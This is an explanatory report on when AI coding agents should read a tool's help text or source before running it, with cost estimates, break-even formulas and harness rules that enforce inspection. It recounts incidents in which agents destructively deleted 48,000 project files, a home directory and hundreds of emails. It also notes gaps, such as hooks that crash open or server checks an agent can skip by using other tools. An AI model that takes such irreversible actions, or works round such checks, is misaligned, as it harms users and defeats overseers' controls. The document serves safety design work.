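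An agent can lose a warning during a long session. When the session outgrows the context window, the harness may compress the earlier part into a summary. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which compression removed the safety instructions, and the agent then deleted hundreds of emails. A warning from a help text could disappear in the same way, perhaps more easily, because a summary is more likely to keep the user's instructions than one line of command output. The agent should therefore reread the relevant lines just before running an important command.

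### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The account comes from a Reddit post, which its author later deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. When Antipov (2026) described the incident in detail in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

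The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror (a second copy) of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to remove the old copy first. That copy contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but point elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and erased the files there. It also damaged the project's `.git` folder, which holds the local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

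Reading the script wouldn't have been enough to prevent this, because the agent had just written it and already had the full source code. If it had also looked up how its deletion routine handled junctions, it could have learned that the routine would follow them. But this is only dangerous if the folder contains junctions, and no manual describes a particular developer's folder, so the agent had to inspect the target as well. On Windows, `dir /AL /S` lists the links beneath a folder without deleting anything.

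Inspecting the target alone might not have been enough either. Some deletion routines remove a junction without touching the files behind it, so an agent that found 614 junctions would still need to know whether its own routine did this. The agent could learn what to look for by reading about the command, then check the folder to see whether the danger was real.

A dry run could have been misleading. Windows treats a file behind a junction as if it were inside the folder that contains the junction, so a preview would probably have listed the live files under the mirror's own path, as though they belonged to the old copy. The total would have been the better clue, because the script logged 55,550 deletions and only 7,332 of those files belonged to the mirror.

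Other recent accidents also depended on what the deletion command targeted. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes a deletion caused by a clash between variables. An agent could make either mistake even if it knew the command's manual thoroughly.

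The first-use inspection rate would miss all three accidents if the agents already knew the commands they used. SafeActBench's rule fits these accidents better because it ties each required fact to the target of the action. In the mirror case, the agent would have to find out where the folder's links led before deleting anything inside the folder.

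## What does inspection cost, and when is it worth it?

Reading a help text typically takes an agent several seconds and costs a few cents. The help command usually finishes in a fraction of a second. Most of the time and money goes to running the language model, which processes the whole session again to request the text and then rereads the text at every later step. An agent should therefore read the help text before almost any action that could do serious damage, but reading it before every harmless command would waste money.

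### The four parts of the cost

The smallest part of inspection's overhead is machine time, the time the computer spends running the read. In SyFI TraceLab's public logs, commands that search, list or print files, such as `grep`, `ls`, `sed` and `tail`, typically finished in a few to tens of milliseconds. But TraceLab could time only shell calls that ran a single program, which leaves out about 85% of Claude's calls, and Codex logs times only in whole seconds. TraceLab also gives no separate figure for help requests, which may take longer than printing a file because they start the program being inspected.

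The extra model step takes much longer than running the help command. The model has to write the help request, wait for the text and then write the real command. SyFI TraceLab found that the median step took 4.6 seconds of model time and 0.1 seconds of tool time. Five seconds is noticeable in a short request, since the median request took 26 seconds, but it is much quicker than asking the user. The median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes.

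The other two parts are the cost of the tokens the agent reads and the cost of keeping them in the model's input for the rest of the session. A help text, for example, is reread at every later step, even after the agent has used it. Providers reduce this second cost with prompt caching. They store text the model has already processed and charge less for rereading it.

Even at the lower price, rereading cached text accounts for most of the cost. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed an earlier version of the same logs, with about 4,300 sessions. Rereading made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, new input 29.2% and the model's output 11.2%. The median Claude step reread about 126,000 tokens and added 857.

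If a harness asks the user to approve each command, the user's time can cost more than everything else in the inspection. A minute from someone who earns $60 an hour costs $1, far more than the model's work. If the harness lets the agent read files freely but asks before it runs programs, reading a script costs less than running its `--help` because it needs no approval.

### The price of one help request

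Suppose an agent has C tokens in its context when it asks for help. The request takes m tokens, the help text has n tokens, and the agent takes K further steps after first reading it. If r is the price of rereading a cached token, w the price of adding a token to the cache and o the price of an output token, the look costs about

c = rC + om + wn + rnK.

The table shows this calculation for a 1,500-token help text, a 50,000-token context and 40 later steps. The prices per million tokens are $0.50 for rereading, $6.25 for adding to the cache and $25 for output, as listed for Claude Opus 4.8 in *MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026).

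| Part of the look | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the context for the extra step | 50,000 × $0.50 per million | 2.5¢ |
| Writing the help request | 100 × $25 per million | 0.3¢ |
| Adding the help text to the cache | 1,500 × $6.25 per million | 0.9¢ |
| Rereading the help text in 40 later steps | 1,500 × 40 × $0.50 per million | 3.0¢ |
| Total | | 6.7¢ |

The total is about $0.07 with caching, but it would be about $0.56 if the provider charged the full input price of $5 per million tokens every time. Caching is a fair assumption because a look happens in the middle of the agent's work. In SyFI TraceLab's logs, 98.1% of the input to Claude's tool-triggered steps came from the cache.

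Newer models can be cheaper. The example costs about 3 cents on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Pricing* lists at $0.20 per million tokens for rereading, $5 for adding to the five-minute cache and $20 for output. However, real contexts are often larger than 50,000 tokens. Claude averaged 226,228 input tokens per step in TraceLab's logs, and at that size the inspection would again cost about 7 cents on Opus 5.5. The example's 40 later steps are reasonable for a fairly long session, since Zhu and colleagues counted 15 tool-triggered steps in the median session and 74 on average.

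An agent can avoid the extra step by printing the tool's help text in the same shell call as a file it was going to open anyway, which lowers the cost in the example to about 4 cents. It still has to run the real command in a later call.

When an agent reads a short text, most of the cost comes from the extra step. The source of `archive_users.py` is roughly 200 tokens long, so reading it would cost about 3.3 cents, only slightly more than reading its shorter help text. A 20,000-token source file would cost about 55 cents, mostly because the agent would carry it through later steps. The instructions for one of Anthropic's skills discourage agents from reading script source for this reason. Searching a long file for the lines that delete or send things is cheaper, but it can miss effects hidden in helper functions.

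### Discovering tools through help text

Hou and colleagues at Scale Labs, the research group of the AI data company Scale AI, published the closest available comparison in July 2026. They built 50 long tasks in two simulated businesses, one with 113 tools and the other with 140. A successful run usually needed 50 to 100 tool calls. In one condition, agents received the tools' definitions in advance through MCP. In another, they used a command line and received only a short note with the program's location and a pointer to `--help` for learning its commands.

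Hou and colleagues generated every command from the corresponding MCP schema and connected both versions to the same back end, so the command-line agents had no extra capabilities. Each agent attempted each task at least four times in each condition.

| Model | Tools | Turns per run | Median time | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | MCP | 16.0 | 423 s | $2.84 | $18.90 |
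| Opus 4.8 | Command line | 42.2 | 597 s | $3.52 | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | MCP | 22.0 | 223 s | $3.51 | $25.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Command line | 45.2 | 267 s | $2.11 | $12.80 |

Both models needed more time and more than twice as many turns at the command line. Hou and colleagues attribute the extra turns partly to looking up commands, but also to retries and to extracting information from the commands' output. They don't report how many turns each activity took.

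Dividing the extra cost by the extra turns doesn't give the cost of an inspection. The result is about 2.6 cents per turn for Opus 4.8 and minus 6 cents for GPT-5.5. Claude Code, which ran Opus, saved large MCP results to files, while OpenAI's Agents SDK, which ran GPT-5.5, kept them in the conversation and sent them again with every call. For GPT-5.5, avoiding those large results probably saved more than the additional turns cost.

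To isolate the cost of discovery, an experiment would have to give one group of command-line agents the full help text in advance and leave another to find it. Hou and colleagues suggest a follow-up of this kind.

The two newest models succeeded about as often at the command line as with MCP, so having to discover the commands did them no obvious harm. Opus 4.6, an older model, did better with MCP on the lighter tasks (11.8% against 7.3%) and better at the command line on the data-heavy ones (17.7% against 8.5%). When agents had both interfaces, they almost always used MCP. They may prefer tools whose definitions they already have, but familiarity with the MCP format could also explain this.

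### Loading definitions in advance or on demand

A harness can put every tool's definition in the prompt so that the agent doesn't have to look them up, but the model then processes all of them again at every turn, including those for tools it never uses. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) calculates the total number of tokens as the combined length of the definitions multiplied by the number of turns. With 120 tools of 395 tokens each and 30 turns, this comes to about 1.42 million tokens.

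Preloading usually costs less than you would expect from the token count, because the definitions don't change and can be cached. At the full Opus 4.8 price, 1.42 million tokens of definitions cost about $7.11, compared with about $0.98 with caching. Cached definitions still take up space in the context window. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) used 40% of its context budget on MCP schemas before reading the user's first message. After its developers switched to loading definitions on demand, it used under 5%.

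Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a typical collection of five servers with 58 tools, which took up about 55,000 tokens, including 26,000 for GitHub's 35 tools. Anthropic's alternative is to load a search tool of about 500 tokens, then only the three to five definitions the agent needs, which take about 3,000. Over 40 later steps at Opus 4.8 prices, the full collection would cost about $1.44, while the definitions found by search would cost about $0.12, including the extra search step.

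OpenAI reported a smaller saving. According to VentureBeat, it found that tool search reduced GPT-5.4's total token use by 47% on 250 tasks, with 36 MCP servers connected and no loss of accuracy. This figure covers everything the model processed, whereas Anthropic's comparison covers only the start of a session. GitHub gives less detail, estimating that a few dozen tool definitions take 10,000 to 20,000 tokens.

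Loading fewer definitions can also help the model choose the right tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets noticeably worse at this once more than 30 to 50 tools are available. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, tool search raised Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%.

Whether to preload a single tool definition or load it on demand depends on how often agents use the tool. At Opus 4.8 prices, a 700-token definition, roughly the size of one of GitHub's, costs about 1.8 cents to preload and carry through 40 steps. Loading it on demand early in the session costs about 4.6 cents because it takes an extra step, but only in sessions that need the tool. Preloading is therefore cheaper if agents need the tool in more than about 40% of sessions. If one search loads several tools, the cost of the extra step is split among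 them and the threshold rises.

This fits Anthropic's advice to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded and defer the rest. Anthropic sees less benefit from tool search when there are fewer than ten tools or when every session uses all of them. One setting in its documentation compares the length of the deferrable definitions with a threshold of 10% of the model's context window. For a million-token window, the threshold would be 100,000 tokens, so the 55,000-token collection would fall below it. A rule based on window size protects space but doesn't necessarily minimise cost.

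*Skill Blocks* (Nakasuji, 2026) tested the same trade-off with skills, which are related to tool documentation but usually describe whole procedures. One group of agents received the complete skill in every prompt. Another received a short core and could load further sections with a tool call. A third received short summaries and could load the full sections. The table shows how much the two on-demand methods changed the input size.

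| Benchmark | Length of the skill | Core, with sections on demand | Summaries, with sections on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthProc (synthetic procedures) | 9,700 tokens | −73.0% | −66.6% |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 8,100 tokens | −35.6% | −39.8% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 6,100 tokens | −62.5% | −52.8% |
| SearchQA (answering questions) | 2,000 tokens | +48.4% | −27.4% |
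| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 1,100 tokens | −12.6% | −3.2% |

For the three benchmarks with many steps (SynthProc, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld), Nakasuji counted each cached token as a tenth of a new one. On-demand loading saved the most when skills were long and agents needed only a small part of them. The ALFWorld skill was short and agents always needed its procedures, so the saving was small, and it nearly disappeared when Nakasuji weighted the agents' longer outputs heavily enough.

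The increase on SearchQA came from an instruction that strongly encouraged agents to load sections before answering. They loaded about two per question and used 48.4% more input, but their accuracy stayed at 84.1%. With summaries, agents loaded a section for only 1.4% of questions. Telling agents to look up everything can therefore be wasteful when a one-line summary is enough. Nakasuji found no significant differences in quality between the methods, but the tests couldn't rule out small ones.

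*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses on a single task, fixing a file in a GitHub repository and opening a pull request. Four harnesses sent all 44 of the GitHub server's tool definitions with every request, and their completed runs used a median of 216,986 input tokens. A fifth, Hermes, sent seven definitions and fetched others on the model's request, and its median was 70,836.

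On-demand loading probably explains only part of this gap. With no MCP server connected, Hermes used a median of 83,954 tokens, while two of the other harnesses used about 300,000 and 410,000, so Hermes already used far fewer tokens than these two for other reasons. Alier Forment and colleagues also caution that they had only four completed Hermes runs with MCP, compared with twelve from the other harnesses.

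An agent working at a command line needs only the shell tool's definition in its prompt. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic gives the size of its bash tool as 325 tokens. The documentation for all other tools stays on disk until the agent opens it.

Looking up commands as needed is useful for very large tools, such as the simulation program PFC described by Han and colleagues. PFC has thousands of commands, and declaring each one as a tool would fill the context window. Its command manual has 241,283 tokens. In one example, an agent browsed the manual level by level for a way to set a particle's velocity. It guessed a command that didn't exist and opened the wrong page before finding the right one. The lookup took 4,291 tokens, equal to 1.8% of the manual's length. A keyword search for the same command took 3,381 tokens.

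The token figures don't include the extra model steps. With three calls, a 50,000-token context and 40 later steps, the 4,291-token lookup would cost about 20 cents at Opus 4.8 prices, compared with more than $6 for loading the whole manual over the same period.

### A break-even rule

We can decide whether an inspection is worthwhile by comparing its cost with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let p be the chance that the planned use of the tool has a harmful effect, and L the resulting loss. Let d be the chance that the inspection reveals this effect if there is one, and h the chance that the agent heeds what it finds.

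Without a look, the expected loss is pL. With a look, the agent avoids the harm only if the look reveals it and the agent heeds it, so the expected loss falls to p(1 − dh)L. The agent also pays c for the look. Looking is better when

c + p(1 − dh)L < pL,

which simplifies to

c < p × d × h × L.

This is a special case of the rule that Liu and colleagues restate, in which the value of information is the harm it prevents.

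Suppose that one use in 500 would be harmful (p = 0.002), the help text reveals half of the harmful effects (d = 0.5) and the agent heeds 80% of the warnings it finds (h = 0.8). If a harmful use would lose $20, reading the help text prevents an expected 1.6 cents of harm but costs 6.7 cents, so it isn't worth it. If the loss would be $200, reading it prevents an expected 16 cents of harm, more than twice its cost. The break-even loss is about $84.

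These probabilities are invented, and nobody appears to have measured them for unfamiliar tools. The break-even loss is inversely proportional to p, the probability of harm. If a tool has a one-in-5,000 chance of causing harm, the break-even loss is about $840. For a private script with "delete" in its description, the chance might be closer to one in 50, which would lower the break-even loss to about $8.40.

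The value of 0.8 for h may be too high, since agents sometimes notice a problem and continue anyway. If h were 0.5, the break-even loss in the main example would rise from $84 to about $134.

The decision is still easy in many cases because possible losses vary far more than the cost of inspection. If a mistake would cost $10,000, a 6.7-cent inspection that leads the agent to avoid 40% of harmful uses is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds about one in 60,000. An agent can rarely be confident that a tool it has never used is safer than that. For a command that only displays information, the possible loss L is close to zero, so inspection isn't worth the cost on safety grounds. A developer who trains agents to inspect tools may therefore also want to penalise unnecessary reading.

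The rule can also help an agent decide what to read. For the deletion in `archive_users.py`, d is close to zero for the help text and close to one for the source code, which costs only about 3 cents to read.

The simple formula leaves out two possible costs. Inspecting a tool can itself cause harm, as when `tools/reset_demo --help` deletes a database, so the expected harm should be included in the cost. Inspection can also cause a false alarm. If one inspection in 100 leads the agent to interrupt the user needlessly, and each interruption costs $1 of the user's time, false alarms add a cent to the average cost of an inspection.

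### Savings from fewer failed calls

A look can pay for itself even when the tool is harmless, by helping the agent write a correct command the first time. If a look prevents g failed calls on average and each costs f, the rule becomes

c < p × d × h × L + g × f.

A failed call requires another model step. With the same context and prices, a call that returns a 200-token error message costs about 3.3 cents. If inspecting the tool prevents one such call, the break-even loss falls from $84 to about $43. If it prevents slightly more than two, inspection is worthwhile even when the tool can do no harm.

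Trying a command can take less work than looking it up when mistakes are harmless and produce clear errors. The agent in Han and colleagues' case study made twelve documentation lookups, which returned 12,882 tokens, and ran 18 small trials in PFC. Five trials produced errors, four of which the agent had run without checking the documentation first. It corrected each error on the next attempt, using what PFC returned. Little was at risk because most of the trials used models with only one or two particles.

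But this approach depends on the tool reporting the mistake. A silent mistake counts in the formula as a loss L rather than a minor failed call. An example is the outdated field name that the calendar ignored in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

The larger saving may come from completing the whole task. In Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment, the median failed run used about twice as many input tokens as the median completed one. Reading documentation might not have prevented those failures, some of which happened because the agent stopped partway or left out the final report. But a look could be worthwhile even if it rarely prevented a failure. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, Opus 4.8 with MCP cost $18.90 per solved task. If a solved task is worth at least that much, a look that raised the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth about 19 cents, nearly three times its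 cost.

### One look for several uses

An agent that reads a help text can use the tool many times without paying for another look, so long as the text stays in its context. If it plans N uses and each carries its own risk, the rule becomes

c < N × p × d × h × L.

With the $20 loss from the earlier example, inspecting the tool once is worthwhile if the agent plans to use it at least five times. For example, the agent might need to delete old builds for five projects, each with different options.

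Multiplying the loss that inspection prevents by N, the number of planned uses, can overstate the benefit. Suppose the danger is a property of the tool, such as `sweep` keeping no builds by default. If the agent would notice the damage after the first use, it would then stop or change its command, so inspection prevents only one loss. If nobody would notice, every use could add to the damage, and multiplying by N is reasonable. A later use can also involve a different subcommand that the first help text didn't cover.

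Agents can save what they learn in a project's instruction file for later sessions. A 60-token note that `sweep` deletes every build unless the user sets `--keep` would cost about 0.16 cents to load and carry through 40 later steps. Looking up `sweep` separately costs 6.7 cents, so the note is cheaper if agents would otherwise do so in more than about one in 43 sessions.

The note stays accurate only until someone changes the script. It should record the tool's version or the script's date, so an agent can quickly check whether the file has changed and reread the help text if it has.

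## Which instructions and software rules make agents look first?

A specific instruction can make most agents read documentation before they act, and a short index of the documentation in the model's context may work better. Only a software rule can guarantee that the agent opens the documentation, though it can't ensure that the agent uses what it finds.

Most of the evidence comes from companies' own tests of coding agents. These tests measure whether agents read guides and write working code, which is related to, but not the same as, inspecting an unfamiliar command before running it.

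### General instructions

An instruction such as "analyse the problem before acting" leaves the agent to decide when it applies and how much analysis is enough. nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* gives a rough idea of the effect of such instructions. In 730 benchmark runs per model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically started editing code 35% of the way through a run, and GPT-5 started at 50%. In sessions from an open-source maintainer, who opened each one with a prompt to read all the related code in full and propose a fix, newer Claude and GPT models started editing at 47% and 63%.

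The prompt may have led to more reading, but it also forbade the agent to change any code until asked, which delays the first edit no matter how much the agent reads. The models, harness and tasks also differed, and the maintainer's sessions were much shorter. Multiplying each percentage by the average number of steps gives about 27 steps before the first edit for Sonnet 4.5 and 15 for the newer Claude models, so the agents with the prompt may have done less before editing.

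In a more controlled test, Lin and colleagues gave agents a general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety, but it barely changed how often the agents acted. Developers also can't count on users to ask agents to read the documentation each time. User instructions triggered only 20.4% of the documentation interactions that Gao and Chen counted.

### Instructions with a specific trigger

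An instruction is easier to follow if it says both when to act and what to do. gptme's lesson on help text lists several such moments, including when the agent is planning a complicated workaround or considering a command it hasn't run before. An agent can usually tell from its context whether it has run a command in this session. It is much worse at judging whether its knowledge is current, since Xu and colleagues' agents were as confident with outdated experience as with valid experience. "Before you first run a script in `tools/`" should therefore be a more reliable trigger than "when a tool is unfamiliar".

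Specific instructions can have large effects. A recommendation in the prompt led most of Orlanski and colleagues' agents to read a library's documentation first. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026) reports a similar effect. Vercel asked agents to write code using features of Next.js 16, its web framework, that were missing from the models' training data. It packaged the documentation as a skill that the agent could choose to load, but in 56% of cases the agent never did.

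Vercel then added an instruction to the project's AGENTS.md file that the agent should explore the project's structure and then load the skill before writing code. With this instruction, agents loaded the skill in more than 95% of cases, and the pass rate rose from 53% to 79%. In a fourth setup, Vercel put an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md instead of using a skill.

| Setup | Code builds | Passes style checks | Passes tests | Overall pass rate |
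|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill available | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill and an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because the test score fell from 63% to 58% when the skill was merely available. That difference could be a single task. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but 19 tasks would produce every percentage in the table, making each task worth about five points. If there were 19, the agent passed five more tasks with the instruction and another four with the index.

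Vercel also doesn't name the model, give the number of runs or explain how it counted retries. It reports the 56% and 95% figures before describing how it replaced ambiguous and flawed tests, so both figures may come from an earlier version of the suite. Above all, the suite measures coding success, not whether agents check what a command deletes.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. When told "You MUST invoke the skill", agents went straight to the documentation and followed its patterns, but they missed things about the project. In one task, they wrote a correct page but left out a required change to a configuration file. When told to explore the project first, they got both right. Vercel gives no counts for this comparison, so the difference could be partly luck. It fits the case of the 48,000 deleted files, where the agent needed to know about the folder as well as the command.

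*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that when developers added a rule to an existing skill, the rule changed agents' behaviour mainly if it named a command or file path that the old version hadn't mentioned. Across four agents, the new rules raised the rate of the intended action by 23 percentage points on average when the skill was already in the context, but by only 12 points when the agent had to decide whether to open it.

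Unopened skills explain only part of that drop. Two of the agents, running on Qwen 3.5-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, opened the skill in almost 90% of runs, but they didn't always act on the rule. The test environment also showed only the first and last 2,000 characters of a file, so an agent could open a long skill and never see a rule in the middle. Developers should put the most important rule near the top.

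When a harness loads skills on demand, the model has to choose from their names and descriptions. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) therefore recommends using the description to explain when to use the skill, in words that include those users are likely to type, rather than to summarize it. A short description may still not be enough to identify the right skill. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a benchmark of 80,000 skills in which automatic selection systems lost 37 to 44 percentage points of accuracy when they couldn't see the skills' full text.

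Even an instruction that every agent follows can achieve little if the documentation lacks the answer, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

### Warnings that the obvious plan will fail

Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) describes a small test from June 2026 in which a warning worked much better than a tip. The task was to upgrade a project built with SharePoint Framework, a toolkit for extending SharePoint. Agents usually tried changing the version numbers in `package.json`, which isn't enough because an upgrade also changes, adds and removes other files. Moving from version 1.21.1 to 1.22.2 takes three upgrades in sequence, and each page of release notes covers only one of them. A separate command-line program can handle the whole sequence.

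Microsoft first added a tip with the exact command to the documentation, but the agent ignored it. With a more direct tip, one run in five used the program. After Microsoft also warned that an upgrade affects several kinds of files and that changing `package.json` alone would make the build fail, all five runs used the program.

With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the two messages worked equally well. The true figure is probably higher, because Microsoft kept rewriting the page until something worked. The article doesn't name the model.

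Microsoft's explanation is that an agent forms a plan from its training before it reads any documentation. The agent can ignore the alternative that a tip offers, but a warning rules the plan out. This is plausible, and it fits Orlanski and colleagues' finding that agents mostly searched libraries for names they already had in mind. But Microsoft didn't record the agents' plans. The warning also contained more information than the tip, including the kinds of files that an upgrade affects, so even an agent with no plan might have found it more persuasive. Showing agents the page before giving them the task could test the theory. If early planning is the cause, the tip should then work nearly as well as the warning.

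A developer can run the agent a few times to see what it does by default and, if that would fail, write down the consequence and the correct alternative. For example, an agent would probably run `sweep` without `--keep`, so the instructions can say "Running `sweep` without `--keep` deletes every stored build" instead of just "see `--help` for options."

Anthropic gives similar advice from its own experience but reports no measurements. It considers a list of known pitfalls the most valuable part of any skill. One of its examples is a test server that reports success even when it hasn't processed a payment notification. Microsoft recommends using such warnings sparingly because it assumes agents will start to ignore them if they appear everywhere. This assumption is reasonable but untested.

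### Documentation already in the context

The most successful setup in Vercel's test put a documentation index in AGENTS.md, which the harness includes in every prompt. The index listed the documentation files for the project's version of Next.js and their locations. Vercel compressed it from about 40 KB to 8 KB, or roughly 2,500 tokens, without lowering the pass rate. Loading the index and keeping it in context for 40 steps would cost about as much as one help request at the Opus 4.8 prices used in the earlier estimates.

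Vercel attributes the perfect score mainly to the agent no longer having to decide whether to look something up. That is only partly true, because the index contained file names, not the documentation itself, so the agent still had to choose a file and open it. The index may have worked as a constant reminder that documentation existed and where to find each topic. Vercel also put an instruction at the top of the index to prefer "retrieval-led reasoning" to knowledge from training, so the test can't separate the effect of the list from that of the instruction.

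Nous Research describes a similar effect in Hermes, its agent harness. When Hermes hid the names of tools it loaded on demand, models sometimes said a capability didn't exist, or ran GitHub's command-line program in the terminal instead of searching for the GitHub tool. Hermes now lists the tools' names with short descriptions. In Nous Research's tests, agents with this list succeeded as often as agents with every definition loaded in advance.

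These results suggest that a project with many private scripts should list them in its instruction file, with a line on what each one changes. But the list has to be correct, as a larger test by the website-building company Wix shows. *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* compared Wix's ordinary documentation, a version that Wix had corrected after studying agents' failures, and skills that various Wix teams had written. Agents built extensions with Wix's command-line tools or wrote scripts for its web services, and each task ran three times with each source.

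Correcting the documentation raised completion of the command-line tasks from 67% to 87% and reduced token use by 35%. The corrections were small, such as adding a missing installation step or making field names consistent. In a separate comparison on command-line tasks, agents completed 85% with the corrected documentation and 78% with skills alone. On the web-service tasks, they completed 80% with either, but were 31% faster with the documentation and used 29% fewer tokens with the skills.

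On some tasks, agents used 30% to 50% fewer tokens with accurate skills than with the documentation. Small mistakes in a skill could cancel that advantage. One skill's code examples lacked an `export` declaration, and the agent tried several alternatives before the code would build, using 39% more tokens. Another skill recommended a library that didn't match the project, so the agent built the same feature twice and used 94% more tokens.

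Wix and Vercel reached different conclusions partly because Vercel varied whether agents read the documentation, while Wix varied what they read. Wix gave each group only one source, so its test can't show which source agents would have chosen. Wix's agents also judged whether they had completed each task, which makes its completion rates less reliable than the results of Vercel's automated tests.

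Wix also noticed that skills made agents "less curious". Agents followed the official procedure closely, and when it didn't quite fit the task, they were less likely to look for a simpler route, which agents with only the documentation sometimes found. A note about an unfamiliar tool in the instruction file may therefore replace inspection rather than encourage it, which is risky once the note is out of date.

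### A skill that discourages reading source code

Anthropic's *webapp-testing* skill helps agents test websites that run on the user's machine. Anthropic instructs agents to always run the skill's scripts with `--help` first, but not to read the source until they have tried the script and found that a customised version is necessary. This is because the scripts can be very large and would fill the context window. The *webapp-testing* listing in the skills.sh directory still had this wording in November 2026.

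An outside security audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *anthropics-webapp-testing* (2026), rated the skill a medium risk, partly because the wording encourages agents to skip code inspection, which the audit calls a standard safety check. If someone hid malicious code in a script, the agent would run it without reading it first.

Anthropic's argument makes sense for a long script from a publisher the user trusts, since good help text contains what the agent needs to write the command. Tessl's *webapp-testing* reports that agents succeed 2.17 times as often with the skill, but that figure covers the whole skill, so it isn't evidence that this instruction helps.

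The argument is weaker for the one helper script the skill lists. *with_server.py*, which starts web servers and then runs a test, is 106 lines and 3.6 KiB, slightly less than the skill's own instructions. Printing the source along with the help text would add about 2.6 cents over 40 later steps at Opus 4.8 prices.

Running `--help` is safe with this script because the code parses its arguments before it starts anything. But an agent has to read the source, not just the help text, to learn that the script treats a server as ready once anything accepts a connection on the chosen port. If another program is already using that port, the agent may test the wrong website and report that everything works.

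The audit's argument also has a weakness, because someone who can replace a script in the skill's folder can probably edit the instructions too, and could write something far worse than "do not read the source". The wording matters more if an attacker can change only the script, or if the agent starts running scripts from other places without reading them. The second seems more likely in ordinary work, although nobody appears to have tested whether the instruction has this effect.

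A rule based on a script's length and origin would be better than a blanket ban. An agent can reasonably start with `--help` for a long script from a trusted publisher. It should first open any script that is short or that someone in the project wrote or changed, because a help request can itself run such a script. The skill could help by listing each script's length and what it starts, changes and stops.

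### Rules that require a look

Model Context Protocol's advice to use software to enforce critical steps also applies to inspection. A harness or server has several ways to require an agent to inspect a tool before first using it.

**On-demand schema loading** hides a tool's definition until the agent looks for it. In Anthropic's version, it works like this:

1. The developer sends every tool definition to Anthropic's servers and marks some of them as deferred.
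2. The model sees a search tool and the definitions that aren't deferred.
3. When the model searches, the servers compare its query with the names, descriptions and parameters of all the tools, and return up to five matches by default.
4. The servers add the full definitions of the matches to the conversation, and the model can then call those tools.

Searching for a tool loads its definition into the model's context before a normal first call. The definition may still omit what the tool deletes, and the model may not use it. A search for one tool can also load four others that the agent never considered, so a log of loaded definitions would overstate how many tools it had inspected. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the loaded definitions disappear when the harness compresses the conversation, and the agent has to search again.

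Other harnesses are less strict. GitHub's Copilot CLI loads every definition in advance when there are fewer than about 30 tools, so an agent may have to look up a tool in one project but not in another. Hermes has separate operations for describing a tool and calling it, but a model can skip the description. If the model calls a deferred tool by its real name, Hermes converts the request and runs it after the usual checks.

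**Read-before-edit rules** apply to files rather than tools. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code used to block edits to files the agent hadn't read in the current conversation. Since version 2.1.208, it has applied this rule in full only to Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models. Newer models can edit an unread file if reading it wouldn't need the user's permission. Every model must still supply the exact text it wants to replace, and that text must appear only once in the file unless the model asks to replace every copy.

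An agent can easily meet the reading requirement without reading much of the file. Printing the first lines with `head` counts, as does a `grep` search that displays a single line. A search that finds nothing used to count, but Anthropic has changed that. The exact-text requirement is harder to meet without looking, because the agent has to know what that part of the file says now. Commands have no equivalent check, so an agent can run `tools/sweep billing` without knowing what the default is.

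**Hooks**, programs that the harness runs at set points, can check commands before they run. In Claude Code, a developer can register a hook that runs before a tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the example of a hook that blocks `rm -rf`, a command that deletes folders without asking. The harness sends the hook the tool's name and the proposed command. If the hook denies the call and gives a reason, the harness blocks the call and shows the reason to the model. If the hook returns nothing, the usual permission rules still apply.

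Anthropic's documentation says that a hook's input includes the location of the conversation log, so a hook can also check what the agent has read. It can therefore block a script until the agent has read it. This ensures that the agent looks first only if the hook recognises the command and works correctly. *Claude Code Hooks Explained* warns that a hook must exit with code 2 to block a call. Exit code 1, the conventional code for failure, doesn't block anything, so a hook that crashes may let every command through without anyone noticing.

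Anthropic describes a hook called `/careful`, which blocks commands that delete files, database tables or running services. Users turn it on only when working with live systems, because having it on all the time would be maddening. A rule that applies only to the first use of a tool should interrupt less often.

**Servers can require a documentation call** by checking for it themselves, but some only request it. Salesforce provides a sample rule that agents "must" use its documentation tools before they write certain configuration files, but the rule is a text file, so the agent can ignore it. Glama's *MCP Context Manager* describes a small server whose analysis tool must finish before another tool will create a project template. According to its documentation, an agent can get round this by creating the files with its ordinary editing tools.

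A stricter server could return a short code with its documentation and require that code in the later call. If the code changed with every new version of the documentation, a call based on an older version would fail. This would ensure that the agent had received the current text, but the agent could still copy the code and ignore the rest.

As Lin and colleagues' results suggest, a forced look probably helps most when the agent would otherwise act without the facts.

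### A sample instruction and a matching rule

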